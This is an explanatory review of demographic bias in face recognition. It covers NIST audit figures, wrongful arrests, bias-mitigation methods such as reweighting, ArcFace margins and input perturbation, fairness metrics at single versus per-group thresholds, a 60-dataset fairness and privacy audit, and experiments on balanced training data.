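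The make-up of NIST's gallery explains only a little of the first algorithm's result. The gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but fewer than half as many West African women. If false alarms come mainly from a person's own group and rise in proportion to its size, the underlying rate is about 60 times the Eastern European rate for East Asian women and 50 times for West African women. The two groups are then almost equally badly off, which is not apparent from the raw figures. Amazon's point about the ACLU's gallery was therefore reasonable, but a gallery would have to be extremely lopsided to produce differences this large on its own.

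ISO/IEC 19795-10, the 2024 international standard that requires NIST's two summary measures, also calls for error rates for each group. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* notes that the standard does not prescribe a single fairness score. It is a standard for reporting, so it also does not set a limit on how much inequality is acceptable. In 2019, Grother and colleagues wrote that nobody had formally set such a limit for any biometric application.

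The same 2026 benchmark illustrates why a single score would be risky. It tested nine small, open multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, by having them rate from 0 to 100 how likely two faces were to show the same person. The benchmark excluded one model because it gave only two different scores. On Racial Faces in the Wild, the model with the most equal false match rates was wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. The most accurate model had an error rate of 35% on African faces and 21% on Asian faces, at the thresholds where false matches and missed matches were equally common.

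African faces had the highest error rate in all eight remaining models on that test set. On the other set, IJB-C, white faces had the highest rate in five of the eight. Some of those differences were small enough to be chance, because the sample had only 670 comparisons between African faces. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models most people use. The results still show that a ranking of groups from one test set may not hold on another.

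### Wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 involving a mistaken face recognition match. Most of those arrested were Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software proposed him as a match for a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed the suspect was not pregnant.

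Nobody can calculate an error rate from nine cases, because the total number of searches is unknown and a mistake enters the record only if someone discovers and publicises it. New York's police made 2,878 arrests after face recognition searches in the first five years of use, but that figure doesn't show how many were mistaken. The cases also don't show that the software was the main cause. Police steered the victim in Gatlin's case towards identifying him. In New York, a victim picked Trevis Williams from a photo line-up although he was eight inches taller than the man she had described.

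NIST's false match rates do not translate directly into a risk of arrest. Software used in police investigations often has no threshold and returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for an officer to review. Grother and colleagues point out that searching this way for someone who is not in the gallery always produces false candidates, whatever the person's race. The risk then depends on whether the officer rejects them. People also find faces of other races harder to tell apart, so the officer may repeat the software's mistake.

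The experiments, audits and arrests all suggest that Black people face a higher risk of error. Because these sources of evidence have different weaknesses, they are more credible together than any one is alone. But they don't establish how large the risk is in police work. The arrests often began with poor photographs, while NIST's audits use reasonably good ones. Majumdar and colleagues degraded their images artificially and counted only missed matches, not the false matches that lead to wrongful arrests.

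Police records could fill much of this gap. The Federation suggests requiring agencies to publish how many searches they run, how often matches lead to arrests and how often the identification proves wrong. If agencies also broke those figures down by race and image quality, researchers could measure the difference in policing, where it does the most harm.

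## Attempts to reduce bias, and the audit of face datasets

### Five ways to reduce bias

Developers can try to reduce bias by changing the training data, changing how the network trains, or correcting a finished model. Singh and colleagues describe examples of all three in the 2022 survey.

Reweighting makes each image from a scarce group count for more in training, without adding new faces. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) gives each image a weight of *N* / (*D* × *N_d*), where *N* is the number of images, *D* the number of groups and *N_d* the number of images from that person's group. With four groups, an image from a group that supplies 10% of the data has a weight of 2.5. The survey's example, by Amini and others (2019), is for face detection. A second network learns the structure of the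 training data, which the software uses to give some images more weight.

Other researchers generate the missing images. Yucer and others (2020) gave faces the racial characteristics of other groups while trying to preserve the features that identify each person. Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) write in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* that this made recognition fairer but less accurate overall. This may be because the software has to separate racial features from those that identify the person, and in real faces the two overlap.

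A third approach changes the margin used in training. ArcFace, a standard training method, gives each person in the training data a direction in feature space and pulls that person's photographs towards it. It adds a margin, typically 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), to the angle between photograph and direction, so the network must separate people more than is needed to tell them apart. RamFace, by Yang and others (2021), sets a different margin for each race, which can force wider separation for the races in which the network confuses people most.

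In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict a trait such as gender from the feature vectors, while the recognition network is trained to make those predictions fail. Dhar and others (2020) used this to remove gender information. If it worked perfectly, comparing two random women would produce scores like those for two random men, so false match rates would be equal. Rates of missed matches could still differ, because they depend on how much photographs of the same person vary. The method also discards useful information, and Linghu and colleagues note that such systems often become less accurate.

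The last approach changes the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. In *Subgroup Invariant Perturbation for Unbiased Pre-Trained Model Prediction*, a study from Singh and Vatsa's group, Majumdar, Chhabra and colleagues (2021) used adversarial perturbation, normally a method of attack, to reduce bias. They learned one pattern of 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels in three colours) and added it to every image. The pattern starts as all zeros, and the software repeatedly adjusts it to raise the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The software averages the loss within each group, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

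They tested the pattern on race and gender prediction, not on recognising people. The table gives error rates in percent for three of their 18 tests, and compares the pattern with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the new dataset:

| Test | Groups | Original model | Fine-tuned | With pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: LFWA model on UTKFace | light / dark skin | 0.1 / 97.5 | 3.6 / 53.4 | 15.4 / 25.2 |
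| Race: MORPH model on UTKFace | light / dark skin | 34.0 / 18.6 | 4.9 / 46.4 | 14.6 / 19.7 |
| Gender: CelebA model on UTKFace | men / women | 43.0 / 47.3 | 15.1 / 33.4 | 34.7 / 35.0 |

LFWA has 9,830 images of light-skinned people and 560 of dark-skinned people, and the original model classified almost everyone in it as light-skinned. The pattern corrected most of this bias without changing the model, although learning it required labelled images from the new dataset.

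In the third result, the fine-tuned model made fewer errors than the pattern for both men and women, yet the pattern scored better on the group's measure of success. That measure averages the error rate with two measures of inequality, so a method with more equal results can score better even if it is less accurate. The pattern scored best on this measure in all 18 tests, including one other gender test where it made more errors than the fine-tuned model for both men and women.

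### Accuracy on Racial Faces in the Wild

The 2022 survey charts published accuracy on Racial Faces in the Wild. Singh and colleagues conclude from the chart that newer algorithms are fairer across the four racial groups.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) built a test set in *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* with 6,000 difficult pairs of photographs for each racial group. Four commercial systems averaged 90.3% accuracy on white faces and 81.9% on African faces, which means they made nearly twice as many errors on African faces.

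Accuracy has risen since then, but the ratio of error rates between groups has hardly changed. An ArcFace network that Wang and colleagues trained on mostly white faces scored 92.2% on white faces and 84.9% on African faces. In 2025 Neto and colleagues trained a similar network on a larger dataset with equal numbers of people from each group, and it scored 96.7% and 93.4%. The gap shrank from 7.2 points to 3.3, but errors on African faces were still about twice as common as on white faces. The accuracy gap can therefore shrink simply because errors have become rarer for every group.

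Linghu and colleagues raise a more basic objection, similar to the one by Grother and colleagues: most papers give each group its own threshold, in this case the one that maximises that group's accuracy. Results with separate thresholds and results with a single one can even disagree about which network is fairer. The table compares two ArcFace networks of different sizes, using the Gini coefficient, where 0 means equal error rates and 1 means that one group has all the errors:

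| Measure | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, separate thresholds | 95.43% | 95.99% |
| Standard deviation across groups, in points | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Gini coefficient for false matches, one threshold | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Gini coefficient for missed matches, one threshold | 0.13 | 0.16 |

With separate thresholds the larger network looks fairer. With a single threshold it looks less fair.

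But the false match figures may be based on very few errors. Every value that Linghu and colleagues report for this test set is close to an odd multiple of 1/33, the pattern that 11 false matches divided among four groups would produce. If there were only 11, moving two from one group to another could explain the whole rise from 0.64 to 0.88. The larger network was also less equal on two other test sets, one of which compares all the photographs within each group, so the direction of the change is probably right. But small differences between methods on Racial Faces in the Wild mean little.

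Some of the survey's methods also look less useful under a single threshold. Linghu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from RamFace, although they had to rebuild it from its description. Fair score normalisation, which adjusts a finished system's scores, left the inequality in false matches unchanged in both networks.

### The five open challenges in 2026

In their 2022 survey, written when many public places required masks, Singh and colleagues asked researchers to test whether covered faces cause more errors for some groups. Their own 2021 experiment with covered noses had begun to explore this question. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 images by perceived ethnicity and sex to test face detection, the step before recognition. They found lower detection rates for Black people. They excluded every image with an extremely hidden face, because such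 images might be more common in one group and distort the comparison. Researchers could still compare groups on milder cases, because the source dataset includes ratings of how hidden each face is.

The second challenge was intersecting groups, such as older dark-skinned women. Linghu and colleagues tested networks on Balanced Faces in the Wild, an 800-person dataset by Robinson and colleagues, and compared only people of the same ethnicity and gender. For each person in a batch of images, their training method picks the ten most similar people from the same ethnic group and trains the network to separate them from that person, because such pairs are the most likely to cause false matches. This reduced the Gini coefficient for false matches from 0.64 to 0.34 in the larger network, but only from 0.44 to 0.42 in the smaller one. NIST's tables remain the more demanding test because they cover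 age, which Linghu and colleagues did not examine.

The third challenge was to make a system fairer without making it less accurate. MixFairFace, a method that blends features from different people in training, raised the smaller network's true match rate on Racial Faces in the Wild from 74.1% to 77.2%. But on IJB-C, a large general test, it lowered the rate from 90.9% to 73.4% at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The method by Linghu and colleagues reached 91.4% on the same test, so a large loss is not inevitable.

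A model's fairness can change with the test set. In *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025) evaluated gender prediction in 266 combinations of model, training method and dataset. Even among datasets with equal numbers of men and women, the same model could be less accurate for women on one and for men on another. A developer who corrects the bias on one dataset may therefore make it worse on another.

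The survey's fourth request was for better benchmark databases, but its own table almost certainly swaps the subject and image counts for Racial Faces in the Wild. It lists 40,607 subjects and 11,430 images, which is impossible if each subject appears in at least one image of their own. Wang and colleagues describe four subsets, each with about 10,000 images of 3,000 people, or roughly 40,000 images of 12,000 people in total.

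Singh and colleagues also complained that databases don't account for variety within broad groups such as "Asian". Neto and colleagues tried to address this by replacing fixed ethnic labels with scores. They trained a classifier to estimate how strongly each face belongs to each of four groups, then repeatedly removed the person with the lowest score from the group with the lowest average. Removing 1,000 of 28,000 people this way reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across groups from 1.39 to 1.17 points. Removing 1,000 people at random reduced it to 1.27, so about half the gain may not come from the scores.

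The scores mattered more when Neto and colleagues removed more people, but the loss of accuracy was also greater. Removing half the people lowered the standard deviation to 0.55 but reduced accuracy for all four groups. They also measured accuracy with separate thresholds, so their results are open to Linghu and colleagues' objection.

Another problem with removing people whose faces are hard to classify is that people of mixed ancestry may be among the first removed, since the classifier measures how easily it can sort a face into a category. The test set is unlikely to reveal any harm to them, because Wang and colleagues kept a person only if most of that person's images received the same racial label. They selected Asian and Indian people by nationality, and white and African people with commercial software.

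The final challenge was that many methods need demographic labels, which privacy rules may prevent developers from collecting. Linghu and colleagues tested two methods that train without such labels, though testers still need them to find out whether a method worked. On Racial Faces in the Wild, MixFairFace made missed matches more equal across groups in both networks, but made false matches more equal only in the larger one. The other method, which adapts margins, also made false matches more equal only in the larger network, and did little for missed matches.

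### The audit of 60 datasets

Singh and Vatsa, with colleagues at IIT Jodhpur and Meta, audited 52 face datasets and eight chest X-ray datasets, scoring each for fairness, privacy and compliance with regulatory norms. *On responsible machine learning datasets emphasizing fairness, privacy and regulatory norms* (Mittal, Thakral and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The scores below come from the 2023 preprint, *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*.

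The fairness score is

*F* = Σ (*r* × *v*) + *l*

The sum runs over sex, skin tone, ethnicity and age. For each of these:

- *r*, inclusivity, is the share of a fixed list of subgroups that appear in the dataset. The list has three categories for sex, six for skin tone, nine for ethnicity and ten for age.
- *v*, diversity, measures how evenly the images are spread over the *k* subgroups present. It equals −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln *k*, where *p* is each subgroup's share, and reaches 1 when all shares are equal.

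The label score *l* applies to the whole dataset. It is 1 if people described themselves, 0.67 if software assigned the labels and 0.33 if other people judged by eye. The maximum for *F* is therefore 5.

For example, a dataset might be 80% male and 20% female, with four equally large ethnic groups, no labels for skin tone or age, and the other labels judged by eye. For sex, *r* is 2/3 because the list includes "other", and *v* is 0.72, which gives 0.48. For ethnicity, *r* is 4/9 and *v* is 1, which gives 0.44. Labels judged by eye add 0.33, so the total is 1.25 out of 5 (1.26 without rounding the parts). An equal split of men and women would raise the total by only 0.19.

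The average fairness score was 0.96 out of 5, and the highest was 2.71, for UTKFace. Compliance averaged 0.58 out of 3, with one point each for institutional approval, the subjects' consent and a way for people to have their data removed or corrected. The auditors gave no point when they found no explicit statement, so some low scores may reflect poor documentation. Even so, 89% of the datasets scored 0 or 1 for compliance, which is strong evidence that consent and removal were not routine.

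The fairness score is less informative because it depends on labels, not directly on who is in the photographs. A dataset without demographic labels scores zero however varied its people are. The group's plastic-surgery and disguise datasets both scored zero for fairness and compliance. The disguise dataset's fairness score is odd, since the audit's description of it lists Indian and Caucasian ethnicity. The label score is also debatable, because Mittal and colleagues rate software above human judges for its consistency, even though software can make the same errors about one group every time.

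A dataset's privacy score starts at six and drops by one for each kind of revealing label, such as names, locations, medical conditions or protected traits. It doesn't drop for recognisable faces. The plastic-surgery dataset scored 5, and the disguise dataset scored 6 although it consists mostly of celebrities' photographs from the internet.

The labels that allow researchers to test for bias also expose personal information, a conflict Mittal and colleagues call the "fairness-privacy paradox". Their overall score, which gives fairness, privacy and compliance equal weight, rises little when such labels are added. If the example dataset had no labels and no compliance points, it would score 0.33 out of 1. Adding its sex and ethnicity labels would raise that to only 0.36, because the lost privacy point would offset most of the gain in fairness. Publishing only overall totals for each group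 would protect individuals better, but researchers could not calculate error rates by group.

### Whether balanced data is fairest

The audit's diversity measure is based on the assumption that equal numbers from each group are fairest. Mittal and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption and acknowledge that a group whose faces are harder to process may need more data.

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tested the assumption directly. They trained networks on 89 different racial mixtures, each with 5,000 people and 18 images per person, and measured bias as the variance in accuracy across the four groups in Racial Faces in the Wild. Some of the ArcFace results, with accuracy in percent, were:

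| Training faces | African | Asian | White | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| African only | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
| White only | 66.5 | 73.1 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 40.9 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |

Training on African faces alone gave less bias and higher average accuracy than training on the balanced set. The 2022 survey reports this as a result for "a specific subgroup" but doesn't mention that training on only white, Asian or Indian faces gave more bias than the balanced set.

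The mixture with the lowest variance was less accurate than the balanced set for every group. As with the perturbation and the halved dataset, judging by equality alone would mean choosing a system that performed worse for every group.

Small differences between mixtures are probably noise. In one case, replacing about 84 Indian people out of 5,000 with African people reduced the variance from 12.2 to 8.2, which is too large an effect for so small a change. The advantage of African faces over the other single groups is more reliable, since it appeared in four kinds of network, with results averaged over five runs. The cause is less certain, but framing may have contributed, since Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training photographs than in the test photographs.

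These results also rely on accuracy within each group, but Linghu and colleagues compared balanced and unbalanced training data at a single threshold. They trained the smaller ArcFace network on a balanced dataset and on one whose racial mix roughly matches the world's population. On Racial Faces in the Wild, the network trained on unbalanced data had the same inequality in false matches as the one trained on balanced data, and less than half the inequality in missed matches. On Balanced Faces in the Wild, its missed matches were more equal, but its false matches were much less equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.82 rather than 0.44. The unbalanced dataset was also about 50% larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance. Training on equal numbers from each group is a reasonable starting point, but developers still need to measure both kinds of error at the threshold they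 plan to use.
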